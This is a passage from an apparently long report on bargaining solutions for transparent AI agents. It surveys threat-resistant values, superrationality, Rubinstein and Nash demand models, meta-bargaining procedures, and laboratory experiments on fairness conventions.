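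The third row shows the first fault, which Diffractor acknowledges. The theorem doesn't cover conditional threats, which hurt the other player only if it doesn't do what the threatener wants. When Bob goes to the beach with the second device, Alice would earn only $40 by following him, so she goes to the airport without being paid. Bob then keeps $100 instead of $80. A more destructive device wouldn't increase his gain, because a player who moves first under this rule never gets more than the most it could earn without being paid. So the ROSE value limits the reward for conditional threats but does not remove it.

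A second fault is that the ROSE value gives almost no profit to a seller who has no other use for the goods. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer who values it at $5 or throw it away. The ROSE value gives the baker one cent, just enough to prefer handing it over, while the coco value would give each of them $2.50. If they negotiate before the baking and the ingredients cost $1, the ROSE value gives the baker $1.01, a profit of one cent. The rule treats refusing to hand over bread in the same way as threatening to damage a cart, because the player gains nothing directly from either, but many people would see the baker's refusal as ordinary bargaining.

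The rule can also have several solutions in the same game when side payments are impossible. As with the coco value, we use the slope of the efficient edge as an exchange rate and look for a division that the calculation returns unchanged. In the four-division example, only one such division gives both players something. It is at about (5.3, 3.8), between the equal-gains and Kalai–Smorodinsky divisions. An advantage of this ROSE division is that it would stay the same if a breakdown suddenly threatened player II with a loss equivalent to 100 tickets, while the Nash solution would move from (8.4, 2.9) to (9.9, 2.1). The ROSE division depends on the disagreement point only through the most that each player could get without making the other prefer no agreement.

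Other feasible sets have three or more ROSE divisions, and the players will rank them differently. Diffractor suggests that the players bargain again over which one to choose, with each player's worst outcome among them as a floor, so that each round leaves less to bargain over. But a stubborn player could still threaten to wreck the last round. Diffractor has not proved that a ROSE division always exists without side payments. The only proof that the rule follows uniquely from simple axioms covers the case in which one player acts and the other can only pay.

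### More than two agents

With three or more agents, threats can come from groups. The usual starting point is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each agent receives the average amount it adds to what the group can get when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time. In a game with threats, however, what a group can get depends on what everyone outside it does.

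Harsanyi extended Nash's variable threats to any number of players in 1963, including cases without side payments. For each way of splitting the players into two sides, the sides play a hypothetical zero-sum game, in which each tries to maximise its own total minus the other's. Let d(S) be the result for side S. Kohlberg and Neyman (2018), in *Games of threats*, show that axioms like Shapley's lead to a single value, which gives each player an average of d(S) over the coalitions that include it. For three players with side payments, player i gets

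⅓ [ d(i alone) + the average of d over the two pairs that include i + d(all three) ].

Suppose Bob no longer has a device, but a third person, Carol, has one that can do $60 of damage to Alice's cart wherever it is. Carol sells nothing. Alone against the other two, she scores −180, because they can still earn 240 minus the damage. She scores 50 with Alice on her side and 10 with Bob, an average of 30. All three together can earn 240. Carol gets ⅓(−180 + 30 + 240) = $30. The same calculation gives Alice $115 and Bob $95, so Alice pays for all of Carol's share and Bob gets what he had without Carol.

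Kohlberg and Neyman call players like Carol "spoilers", and emphasise that the value takes account of what spoiling would cost them. If using the device would cost Carol $60, she would get nothing. In *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), they extend the value to players with private information, and show that for two players it is the coco value. Under their first axiom, everyone gets the same amount if no group of players has an effective threat. Anyone who accepts this axiom also accepts that threats are the only reason for unequal shares.

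The number of hypothetical contests grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents can split into two opposing sides in more than 500,000 ways, and the calculation needs a result for each. Transparency would let the agents check one another's options, but they would still have to solve every contest or agree on how to estimate the answer.

The ROSE value is harder to extend. Diffractor first tried treating each coalition as a single player and then applying Shapley's formula, but this could give an agent less than it could secure alone. In the example, a group house counts a bomb as a member, and the bomb will explode unless someone gives it a dollar. Most coalitions would rather have the bomb on the other side, because their opponents then have to pay it. Its value is therefore negative, so nobody gives it enough and it explodes. In the final version, all the agents move in a random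 order instead of forming two sides, which guarantees each agent at least what it could secure alone.

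## Does strategic reasoning single out one division?

Every rule so far, including the rules for threats, rests on axioms that both agents would have to accept. Some theorists instead assume only that the agents reason well about each other, and ask whether this alone would lead both to the same division.

### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, introduced superrationality in a magazine column in 1983. He thought that two people who reason correctly about the same game should reach the same answer, just as two people who correctly add the same figures get the same total. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) quotes the central step: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would then make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual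 defection. Both cooperate because both prefer the first outcome.

Critics call this magical thinking, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. The premise is easier to justify for programs. If each can verify that the other has the same code and input, it can infer that their outputs will match.

Even in symmetric games, though, the argument depends on how the options are named. Suppose two copies of a program each choose heads or tails, and each wins a dollar if their choices match. They will always win. Swapping the names of one player's options turns this into a game they win only if their choices differ. They will then always lose, unless each has its own source of random numbers, which lets them win half the time.

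In an asymmetric game, we have to decide what counts as "choosing alike" before we can apply the argument. The four-division example allows several readings of that phrase.

| What the players choose alike | Best common choice | Division |
|---|---|---|
| A number of tickets to demand | 4.1 | (4.1, 4.1) |
| A fraction of their own best payoff | 68% | (6.8, 3.4) |
| A division, before a fair coin assigns the roles | The largest total | (9.9, 2.1) |
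| A division, once they know their roles | None, since they rank the divisions in opposite orders | None |

The first three readings lead to the equal-gains, Kalai–Smorodinsky and utilitarian solutions, respectively. Choosing between them means deciding which of player I's options corresponds to which of player II's, which is very close to the original dispute about fairness. The third reading, which looks the most neutral, requires each player to weigh a ticket in one role against a ticket in the other. It also requires player II, who already knows its role, to honour the choice it would have made without knowing it.

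### Two attempts to extend it

Fourny tries to extend superrationality to asymmetric games without matching up the players' options. He assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that both would still be true if they had chosen differently. Fourny calls the outcome that survives these assumptions the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. One example is this game, in which the first player chooses the row and the second chooses the column.

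| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (0, 2) | (2, 3) |
| **B** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

The first player can guarantee itself at least 1 by choosing B, and the second can guarantee itself at least 1 by choosing D. Neither would knowingly accept an outcome that gives it less, which rules out (0, 2) and (3, 0). With those gone, the first player can guarantee itself 2 by choosing A, which rules out (1, 1) and leaves only (2, 3). In a larger example, the procedure selects (6, 8), while the only Nash equilibrium gives (5, 6).

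Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium, and that any such equilibrium is efficient. But some games have none, including Chicken and the standard version of the concert game. In a sample of 12 million games with three options for each player, about 9 million had such an equilibrium.

In the four-division example, suppose each player may demand only the number of tickets it gets at one of the four corners. Player I can guarantee itself 4.1 tickets by demanding 4.1, and player II can guarantee itself 2.1 by demanding 2.1. A clash gives both players nothing, so they rule out every clash. But then player I can guarantee itself 9.9 by demanding 9.9, and player II can guarantee itself 4.1 by demanding 4.1. No division gives player I 9.9 and player II 4.1, so the procedure eliminates every outcome.

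The procedure uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes, which severely limits it in bargaining. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that when two agents have infinitely many divisions to choose from, a rule that uses only their rankings must always favour the same agent completely or always pick disagreement. To reach a compromise, a rule must also use some information about how strongly each agent prefers one division to another.

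Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, starts from the problem that programs that read each other have too many equilibria. For example, two players might submit the same program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself only 60% of the time and defects against everything else. Neither player can gain by switching programs, although both would do better with full cooperation. Kosoy describes this as an infinite tower of threats, in which each player threatens to punish a failure to cooperate 60% of the time, then threatens to punish a failure to make that threat, and so on.

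Kosoy's proposal stops the tower at a finite level. At the first level, each player chooses a policy for responding to the other's action, and each policy must have at least one action that it sometimes takes whatever the other player does. The two policies then respond to each other until the actions settle into a stable pattern, and each player gets their average payoff from that pattern. Kosoy keeps only the equilibria that are robust to small random errors, where mistakes that lower a player's payoff more are rarer. Kosoy believes that this leaves mutual cooperation as the only first-level outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but gives no proof.

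Kosoy leaves open whether the outcomes are efficient in other games, and the post doesn't analyze a bargaining game. In a reply to a comment, Kosoy says that the result depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Shapley's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the proposal, but nobody knows yet which division it would pick.

### Demands under slight uncertainty

In 1953, besides deriving his solution from axioms, Nash modelled bargaining as the demand game described earlier in this report, in which every efficient division is an equilibrium. He narrowed these equilibria down by supposing that the players are slightly unsure which pairs of demands are feasible. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) surveys the research that followed.

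In Serrano's version, two people demand shares x₁ and x₂ of a pie whose exact size they don't know. Let F(s) be the probability that the pie is smaller than s, and let f be the corresponding density. Each person's expected payoff is

uᵢ(xᵢ) · [1 − F(x₁ + x₂)].

Asking for slightly more raises the first factor and lowers the second. At the best demand, these two effects cancel:

uᵢ′(xᵢ) · [1 − F(x₁ + x₂)] = uᵢ(xᵢ) · f(x₁ + x₂).

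F and f depend only on the sum of the demands, so they have the same values for both people. Rearranging the two conditions gives

u₁(x₁)/u₁′(x₁) = u₂(x₂)/u₂′(x₂) = [1 − F(x₁ + x₂)] / f(x₁ + x₂).

The first equality is also the condition for maximizing u₁u₂ when the shares add up to a fixed total. As the uncertainty shrinks, that total approaches the true size of the pie, and the demands approach the Nash solution. This holds for every equilibrium in which the two have some chance of agreeing. The exceptions are equilibria in which both ask for so much that neither could make agreement possible by lowering its own demand alone.

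Each player raises its demand until asking for 1% more would lower the chance of agreement by 1%. Suppose the two players demand (6.8, 3.4). For player I, 1% more is 0.068 tickets, which takes the demands as far past the edge of the feasible set as player II asking for 0.021 more tickets would. For player II, 1% more is 0.034 tickets. Player I can therefore raise its demand by the same percentage at less risk, and it keeps this advantage until the demands reach the corner at (8.4, 2.9). Beyond the corner the edge is steeper, and player II has the advantage.

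The resulting division depends on the form of the uncertainty. If a fixed rule shares out whatever the players leave unclaimed, the limit is a weighted Nash solution, with weights that depend on that rule. *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization* (Nakayama, 1988) derives the unweighted solution from three conditions on what each player believes about the other's choice. Players who hold such beliefs will agree, but we still need a reason why they should hold them.

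Transparent agents could also be unsure what is feasible, but the argument would still fail for them, because it assumes that asking for slightly more only slightly raises the chance of a clash. If both players submit program A, adjusted to ask for a little less than (6.8, 3.4) so that the demands almost certainly fit, asking for even 1% more triggers the full punishment. The pair is still an equilibrium, and the same construction works for nearly any other division. When each demand can depend on the other player's program, slight uncertainty therefore doesn't narrow down the equilibria the way it does when demands are fixed numbers.

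The programs' authors do face a different uncertainty, since neither knows which program the other will submit. But this needn't favour the Nash solution. An author who is 90% sure of meeting a program that accepts only the Kalai–Smorodinsky division has good reason to accept that division.

### Alternating offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the players take turns making offers until one of them accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Delay hurts the players, either because they are impatient or because the talks may collapse after any refusal. Rubinstein proves that only one outcome is possible if the players never make a threat they would not want to carry out when the time came.

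Suppose each refusal carries a 10% risk that the talks end and both players get nothing. In the four-division example, player I then offers (8.6, 2.8) whenever it is its turn, and player II offers (7.7, 3.1). If player II refuses 2.8, it has a 90% chance of getting 3.1 in the next round, which is worth 2.8, so it may as well accept. Player I may as well accept 7.7 for the same reason, since 90% of 8.6 is 7.7. The first offer therefore succeeds, and whoever makes it has a small advantage.

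Player I offers (a, δd) and player II offers (δa, d), where δ is the chance that the talks continue, so both offers have the same product of payoffs, δad. As δ approaches 1, the offers converge on the point where the product is largest. With a 1% risk of collapse, they are already (8.41, 2.89) and (8.33, 2.92).

Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky established this link with the Nash solution in 1986. If the players discount the future at different rates, r₁ and r₂, the limit is a weighted Nash solution in which player I's weight is r₂/(r₁ + r₂). The division moves to about (9.2, 2.5) if player II's rate is twice player I's, and to about (6.6, 3.4) if player I's rate is twice player II's. Unlike Nash's axioms, this model derives the weights from the players' discount rates.

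Other details also affect the answer. If a buyer and a seller split a large deal into many tiny portions and make alternating offers over each in turn, they reach Kalai's proportional solution instead. A buyer who is short of cash would rather settle everything in one round, while the seller would prefer the tiny portions, so they disagree about the procedure before bargaining begins. Serrano notes that with three or more players, there are again many equilibria if each responder can veto the deal. One remedy is to let players who accept an offer leave with their share while the others continue bargaining.

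Delay may well be bad for AI agents, since computing time is expensive and an opportunity may pass while they bargain. But they could also commit themselves in advance, and Rubinstein's model predicts a unique division only because it excludes such commitments. If player II's code rejects anything below 3.4 in every round, whatever the consequences, player I does best to offer (6.8, 3.4) at once. An ordinary bargainer couldn't credibly threaten this, because they would rather take 2.8 than wait. Player I's author could write a program that is just as inflexible, which would lead to the commitment races described earlier.

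Nash knew that his game needed something to hold the players to their demands, and wrote of "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". Readable source code can also enforce commitments, but it can enforce almost any division.

### Other procedures, other rules

Hervé Moulin devised a procedure in 1984 that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Each player bids a number between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder makes an offer. If the other player refuses, the refuser gets to dictate the division with a probability equal to the winning bid, and otherwise both get nothing. Dictating is worth 10 to player I and 5 to player II.

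Suppose the winning bid is 0.68. If player I wins, it must offer player II at least 68% of 5, which is 3.4, and it keeps 6.8. If player II wins, it must offer player I at least 6.8 and keeps 3.4. At this bid, neither player minds who wins. At a lower bid, each would rather win, so they bid higher, and at a higher bid, each would rather lose.

Serrano contrasts bargaining under slight uncertainty or with very little loss from delay, where each player considers only small changes near the final agreement, with Moulin's game, where each considers what would happen if one player took everything. The dispute over unused options was about the same difference. A small change in the rules can be enough to change which solution results. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a single procedure that gives the Nash solution if the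 players can't revise their claims and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely.

The same procedure can produce the division picked by any bargaining solution. If both players name that division, they get it, and otherwise they get something bad. Serrano calls this procedure trivial and says it sheds no light on any particular solution. Programs A and B do almost exactly the same thing.

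### Bargaining over the rule itself

Perhaps agents who hold different rules could bargain over the rules. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) describes a procedure in which each player names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions conflict, the procedure removes every division that gives a player more than that player's own solution did. The players then apply their solutions to the remaining divisions, and the process repeats as often as necessary.

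Suppose player I names the Nash solution and player II names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Player I claims 8.4 and player II claims 3.4, so the procedure removes any division that gives either player more than it claimed. The Nash solution is still (8.4, 2.9), because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes, because player I's best payoff has fallen from 10 to 8.4 and player II's from 5 to 3.4. It now gives player II 3.12. In the following rounds player II's payoff falls to 3.00 and then 2.95, approaching the 2.9 it gets under the Nash solution.

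Van Damme proves that when two players can each name any solution from a large class, the only equilibrium is for both to name the Nash solution. Trockel reaches the same conclusion in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002), using a procedure that allows every bargaining solution and any number of players.

Van Damme's procedure is less useful to two agents with different standards than these results suggest, because it works by removing options and so favours a rule that doesn't respond to their removal. The equal-gains solution is also such a rule. If player II named it, player II would keep claiming 4.1 while player I claimed 8.4, and the procedure would stall. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) points out that the procedure can also waste part of the surplus, and proposes a repair. If player I names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution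 and player II names the Nash solution, they claim only 6.8 and 2.9. These claims are compatible, so the players stop there, although either could have had more without leaving the other with less.

Which solution strategic reasoning favors depends on the procedure. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is optimal. In *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, Naeve-Steinweg (1997) modifies Chun's procedure so that only the equal-gains solution is always an equilibrium.

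In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, Anbarci and Yi (1992) raise the disagreement point in stages instead of removing options. Suppose each stage guarantees each player the smaller of the two amounts proposed for that player. If one player proposes the Nash solution and the other proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the new disagreement point is (6.8, 2.9). From that point, both solutions pick the same division, (7.6, 3.15), which neither player proposed at the start.

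Two programs could easily carry out any of these procedures. But player I would prefer van Damme's, player II would prefer Naeve-Steinweg's modification of Chun's, and a procedure for choosing between procedures would raise the same problem. Still, a dispute over procedures may be easier to settle than one over tickets if the agents expect to use the procedure many times and in both roles.

### Gauthier's argument from visible dispositions

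The philosopher David Gauthier studied a situation closer to that of transparent agents than the economists did. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that it can be rational to be a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps agreements with others of the same kind even when they would gain by cheating. His argument requires people to be "translucent", meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by guessing. Those who would cheat then lose opportunities to cooperate.

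Gauthier also argued for particular terms. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get from cooperating without driving the other away. An agent's relative concession is the part of its possible gain that it gives up:

(aᵢ − xᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ).

Gauthier thought that a rational agent would not make a larger relative concession than it needed to, or expect an equally rational partner to. He concluded that they should make the largest relative concession as small as possible, a principle he called minimax relative concession. At (8.4, 2.9), player I concedes 16% and player II concedes 42%. At (6.8, 3.4), both concede 32%, and every other division requires one of them to concede more. For two agents, the principle gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Gauthier measured gains from a disagreement point that excludes whatever either party has won by making the other worse off, so threats don't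 help.

Comparing concessions can instead lead to the Nash solution. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that at each step of a negotiation, the bargainer who would lose the smaller share of its own proposal by accepting the other's should give way. Suppose player I proposes (9.9, 2.1) and player II proposes (4.1, 4.1). Player I would lose 59% by accepting and player II would lose 49%, so player II moves to (6.8, 3.4). Now player I would lose 31% and player II 38%, so player I moves to (8.4, 2.9). At the next step the figures are 19% and 15%, and player II accepts. Harsanyi showed that this method leads to the Nash solution in general. The two methods differ in whether the players measure a concession from their first claims or from their latest proposals, and it is hard to see why reason alone should require either.

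Gauthier gave up minimax relative concession in favour of the Nash solution in *Uniting Separate Persons* (1993), then returned to equal proportions in *Twenty-Five On* (2013) under the name "maximin proportionate gain".

The philosopher Peter Danielson tested the first half of Gauthier's theory by writing it as code. The players in *Artificial Morality* (1992) are short programs that can examine each other before they act. Danielson found that Gauthier's constrained maximiser wasn't the most successful cooperator, because it cooperates even with programs that would cooperate with anyone. A "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only when that is necessary to get the other program to cooperate, exploits those programs and still cooperates with its own kind. PrudentBot, the later program described above, follows a similar principle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, such programs only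 decide whether to cooperate, because the game fixes what each gets if both cooperate.

In the second half of the theory, Gauthier wanted constrained maximisers to refuse terms that are far from fair, since otherwise others would exploit them. This requires more than visible dispositions, because two maximisers who measure fairness differently will refuse each other's terms, like the two systems in Kokotajlo's example.

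Nash's demand game and Rubinstein's alternating-offers model give the sharpest predictions, but only for players who can't make their demands depend on the other's program or bind themselves to refuse an offer. Transparent agents can do both. Superrationality and Gauthier's theory of dispositions suit transparent agents much better, but they don't provide a way to choose between several measures of "alike" or "concession" that are equally available to both agents.

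The economist Robert Sugden, writing about Gauthier's theory in the early 1990s, doubted that any such argument could succeed. Gauthier assumes that there is some agreement every rational person would expect every other to accept. If there is one, each party can work out what it is. But Sugden saw no reason to assume that such an agreement exists, and without that assumption rational bargainers can't deduce what to expect of each other. They have to learn it from experience, including from the conventions that people around them already follow.

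## Which divisions do people agree on in the laboratory?

If bargainers have to learn from experience what to expect of each other, we can observe that learning in the laboratory. The four-division example comes from an experiment with 252 students at the University of Michigan. Binmore and colleagues tried to establish each of the four divisions as a convention in different groups, then recorded whether it lasted.

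### Learning a convention

Each group had 12 students, who sat at separate computers and played Nash's demand game 50 times. They changed partners after every game and played each role about half the time. They practised for the first ten games against robots whose demands drifted towards one of the four solutions, then played each other for the other forty. The screen showed the latest demands of every possible partner. In most groups it also showed how much any demand would earn on average if those partners repeated their latest demands. After every ten games, the computer held a separate lottery for each student, with a prize of $10.

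The table gives the median demands of players I and II, averaged over the groups in each row.

| Division the robots approached | Groups | First two real games | Last two real games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains (4.1, 4.1) | 5 | (4.8, 3.8) | (6.7, 3.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (6.8, 3.4) | 3 | (6.5, 3.3) | (7.6, 3.2) |
| Nash (8.4, 2.9) | 3 | (8.0, 3.0) | (8.3, 3.0) |
| Utilitarian (9.9, 2.1) | 5 | (9.0, 2.3) | (8.5, 2.8) |
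| Equal gains, without the display of average earnings | 5 | (5.0, 3.9) | (7.3, 3.3) |

By the end of practice, the students were playing close to whichever division the robots had approached, so any norms they brought with them were easy to displace. But the equal-gains and utilitarian divisions did not last, and the utilitarian groups began to move away from theirs in the first few real games.

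The game's equilibria explain where the groups ended up. Binmore and colleagues had slightly blurred the edge of the feasible set, creating the uncertainty that Nash used to narrow down the equilibria of his game. The students could make demands only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, which gives the game twelve equilibria in which the players have a chance of agreeing. These run from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5), and nearly every group finished very close to one of them. The equal-gains and utilitarian divisions are outside this range. At (4.7, 3.8), where two of the equal-gains groups began their real games, player I could earn over 0.7 tickets more by changing its demand. By the last games, neither player could typically gain more than about 0.03 tickets, or a third of a cent, by doing so.

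The experiment could not show whether people prefer the Nash solution to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because both lie within the range of equilibria. If players could demand any amount, the only equilibrium would be near the Nash solution. Demands instead moved in steps worth about a cent, which allowed other equilibria. Binmore and colleagues had assumed the steps were too small to matter. On average, the three Kalai–Smorodinsky groups ended about halfway to the Nash division, with one moving most of the way and the other two moving less. These results don't show whether the Kalai–Smorodinsky division would have survived if it had been outside the range, and Binmore and colleagues found it hard to redesign the feasible set to find out.

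After the last game, the students said what they thought was a fair amount for each player. In the groups that had started near equal gains and had the full display, the median answer for player I was between 5.6 and 7.1 tickets. In the utilitarian groups, it was between 7.9 and 9.0. Across groups, the median answer rose almost one for one with the median final demand, although individual students' answers varied much more. About a third of the students said people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, and the rest said using one's bargaining power was acceptable.

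So groups from the same university came to see different divisions of the same tickets as fair, depending largely on which robots they had practised against. This makes it harder to settle a dispute between two agents by asking what people consider fair. The agents' designers might sincerely disagree because they were used to different conventions.

The display may have encouraged the students to look for their most profitable demand. The groups in the last row of the table moved just as far without seeing average earnings, which is some reassurance, but they could still see everyone's latest demands. Binmore and colleagues had also simulated players who adjusted their demands step by step, and these players moved away from their starting division much more slowly than the students did. They attribute the difference to a lack of variation among the simulated players. If they are right, a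 population of very similar programs might keep an unstable convention for longer than people would.

### Equal chances or equal money

In the Michigan experiment, a ticket was worth the same to both players. Alvin Roth and several co-authors studied "binary lottery games", in which two players divide 100 such tickets but each plays for a personal prize. The prizes may differ, so a ticket may be worth more money to one player than to the other. Tickets still measure utility, so a bargaining solution that uses only the feasible set and the disagreement point must divide them the same way whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

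Roth and Malouf's *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982) describes a game of this kind from their 1979 experiment, with prizes of $1.25 and $3.75. Eight pairs, in which each player knew only their own prize, divided the tickets almost equally. In eleven other pairs, both players knew both prizes, and the one with the smaller prize got 34.6 more tickets than the other on average. Most of these pairs moved towards equal expected winnings, but on average they stopped short of the 50-ticket difference this required.

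A follow-up experiment expressed the prizes in chips. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, report that players who knew how many chips the other could win, but not what the chips were worth, still divided the tickets about equally. When players knew the dollar values, their agreements shifted, as before. Players seem to have treated money as a relevant basis for comparison and chips as an irrelevant one, even though they could have made equivalent arguments from either.

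Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge of the prizes affected the agreement. One player could win $20 and the other $5. Agreements clustered around two divisions of the lottery tickets: 50 each, and 20 for the $20 player with 80 for the $5 player, which equalizes expected money. Which division a pair came closer to depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Pairs were also more likely to end without an agreement when the players weren't sure what the other knew.

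Transparency could make AI agents less likely to fail to agree because of uncertainty about each other's knowledge, but reading the other's code might also give the agent with less at stake a reason to ask for more. An owner with a large stake may therefore prefer to hide it.

Players who cannot compare money may equalise whatever they can see. Roth and Malouf ran another experiment in which player 1 gave up two chips for each extra chip player 2 received. Player 1 could get up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 75 and 37.5. Both players could see this trade-off, but neither knew what the other's chips were worth. They usually settled on 50 chips each. The average difference between their shares was between 2 and 7 chips, while both solutions predict a difference of 37.5.

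### Precedent

Roth and Schoumaker suspected that these agreements depended on what each player expected the other to accept, and tested this by changing those expectations. One player could win $40 and the other $10. Each stated a demand, and if the demands conflicted, each could repeat their own or accept the other's offer. Everyone played 25 times.

Two groups of ten players faced computer programs as their first fifteen opponents, but believed they were playing people. The programs steered one group towards 20–80, which gives equal expected money, and the other towards 50–50. Half the players in each group met programs that never gave way, and the other half met programs that almost always did. A third group played only among themselves. For the last ten games, everyone bargained with members of their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15.

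| Group | Average tickets for the $40 player, when the pair agreed | Failures to agree, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 20–80 | 27.3 | 9 |
| No training | 43.2 | 15 |
| Trained on 50–50 | 49.7 | 9 |

The gap between the groups did not shrink over the ten games. The trained groups failed less often, though with so few games this could be chance. The evidence for the main result is weaker than 150 independent games would provide, because each row comes from ten people who played each other repeatedly.

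Training lasted in Roth and Schoumaker's experiment but wore off for two of the four divisions in Michigan. One reason may be that Roth and Schoumaker's players had only ten games in which to drift, while the Michigan players had forty. The rules also matter. Roth and Schoumaker's game had no blurred edge, so every efficient division was an equilibrium and precedent could hold players at either 20–80 or 50–50. In Michigan, players could gain by leaving the equal-gains and utilitarian divisions, and precedent did not keep them there.

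Program games also have an equilibrium at almost every division, so records of earlier deals could strongly influence which one transparent agents choose, even if the first deal was arbitrary. But in this experiment both players in each pair had learned the same precedent. Roth and Schoumaker did not test the harder case for agents from different developers, in which a $40 player who expects 50 tickets is matched with a $10 player who expects 80.

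### Testing the axioms

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) tested the axioms with 210 people in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens between two farms, and could chat and exchange offers freely. Each egg earned its owner a euro cent or a yen. Across twelve versions of the game, the farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how many hens each farmer would have without an agreement, and whether high earnings were taxed.

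Overall, 86% of pairs agreed, and 99% of the agreements used all the hens, which supports efficiency. When the farms were identical, 94 of 105 pairs divided the hens equally, as symmetry requires. A tax that affected only earnings above what pairs usually agreed on made no significant difference, in line with independence of irrelevant alternatives. A tax that ruled out the usual agreement lowered the taxed farmer's earnings by about 11 units, in line with individual monotonicity.

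The agreements violated scale invariance. When one farmer's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still gave each farmer 75 hens, but the most common agreement gave 50 hens to the farmer with the better hens and 100 to the other, so that both earned 100. An earlier face-to-face experiment by Nydegger and Owen, which Roth and Malouf describe, had the same result. Ten pairs divided 60 chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other, and every pair gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second.

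The scale invariance axiom concerns utility, however, and these experiments rescaled money. If people dislike earning less than their partner, changing the value of one farmer's hens also changes how much both farmers like each agreement. The new problem is then not just a rescaled version of the old one, so someone could accept scale invariance and still choose equal earnings. If an AI agent's owner had such preferences, the agent's utility function would need to include them, or the agent would have no reason to compare its earnings with the other agent's.

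Some people even gave up money for equality. In one version, the farmers would earn 180 and 30 without an agreement. The table shows what they would get under different rules. "Deal-me-out", a rule from earlier experiments, divides earnings equally unless one side would earn more without an agreement, in which case that side gets exactly that amount and the other gets the rest.

| Rule | Earnings in this version | Average distance from agreements, all versions | Share of agreements that match, all versions |
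|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | (180, 60) | 11.7 | 43.0% |
| Equal gains | (200, 50) | 15.2 | 24.4% |
| Nash | (210, 45) | 17.3 | 27.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (210, 45) | 17.3 | 12.7% |
| Equal earnings | (100, 100) | 20.6 | 45.5% |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because the rules often give the same division. Equal earnings was the most common agreement, but deal-me-out was closest to the actual agreements on average, because most unequal agreements left each farmer at least as well off as no agreement would have. Navarro and Veszteg did not test the utilitarian solution.

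When the disagreement payoffs were 180 and 30, the better-placed farmer accepted less than 180 in just over half of the agreements. Exactly equal earnings accounted for about a third of agreements when equality meant the better-placed farmer giving up 17% of their disagreement payoff, about a fifth when it meant giving up 44%, and none when it meant giving up 62%. Nearly two-thirds of the pairs that failed to agree in any version did so because the worse-placed farmer refused to earn less than the other.

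These results are probably a poor guide to how a program told only to earn as much as possible would behave, because it would never accept 100 when it could have 180. They are more useful for predicting how people would react to their agents' agreements. An owner who refuses to earn less than the other side may reject the Nash solution even when it would make both owners better off.

### When equality costs something

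People usually choose efficiency over strictly equal gains when equality would only waste money. In one of Roth and Malouf's games, player 1 could have up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, whatever the other got. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose (60, 30) and one chose (30, 30).

Galeotti and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the equal division is efficient but has a smaller total. Their 112 subjects in Norwich played 22 games in pairs. In each game, the two partners could chat and had two minutes to agree on one of two or three contracts. The next table shows how often pairs chose the equal contract as it paid less.

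| Equal contract | When the alternatives were (40, 120) and (120, 40) | When the only alternative was (40, 120) |
|---|---|---|
| (80, 80) | 95% | 93% |
| (70, 70) | 83% | 91% |
| (60, 60) | 79% | 64% |
| (50, 50) | 46% | 32% |
| (40, 40) | 4% | 5% |
| (30, 30) | 7% | 0% |

People cared about equality, but they agreed on it less often when it meant giving up more money. The share of equal agreements fell gradually, then dropped to almost nothing once an unequal contract could make one player better off without making the other worse off. People also chose unequal contracts more often when those contracts became more unequal. When the equal contract paid 50 each and the alternatives paid one player 40, raising the other player's payment from 70 to 120 and then 240 reduced equal agreements from 71% to 46% and then 36%.

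No single rule predicts this gradual change if players care only about their own earnings. The Nash solution would switch from the equal contract to an unequal one between (70, 70) and (60, 60). With two alternatives, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would keep the equal contract down to (50, 50). Either solution could produce the gradual decline if some people dislike inequality and some care about their partner's earnings.

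If independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, removing one of the unequal contracts should not make the equal contract less popular. But averaged over all games, pairs chose the equal contract 40% of the time when there were two unequal alternatives and 35% of the time when there was one. The difference is small and did not appear in every game. Galeotti and colleagues think the equal contract looks like a compromise when each player has a favourite unequal contract, and less so when only one player does. This resembles Luce and Raiffa's argument about aspirations.

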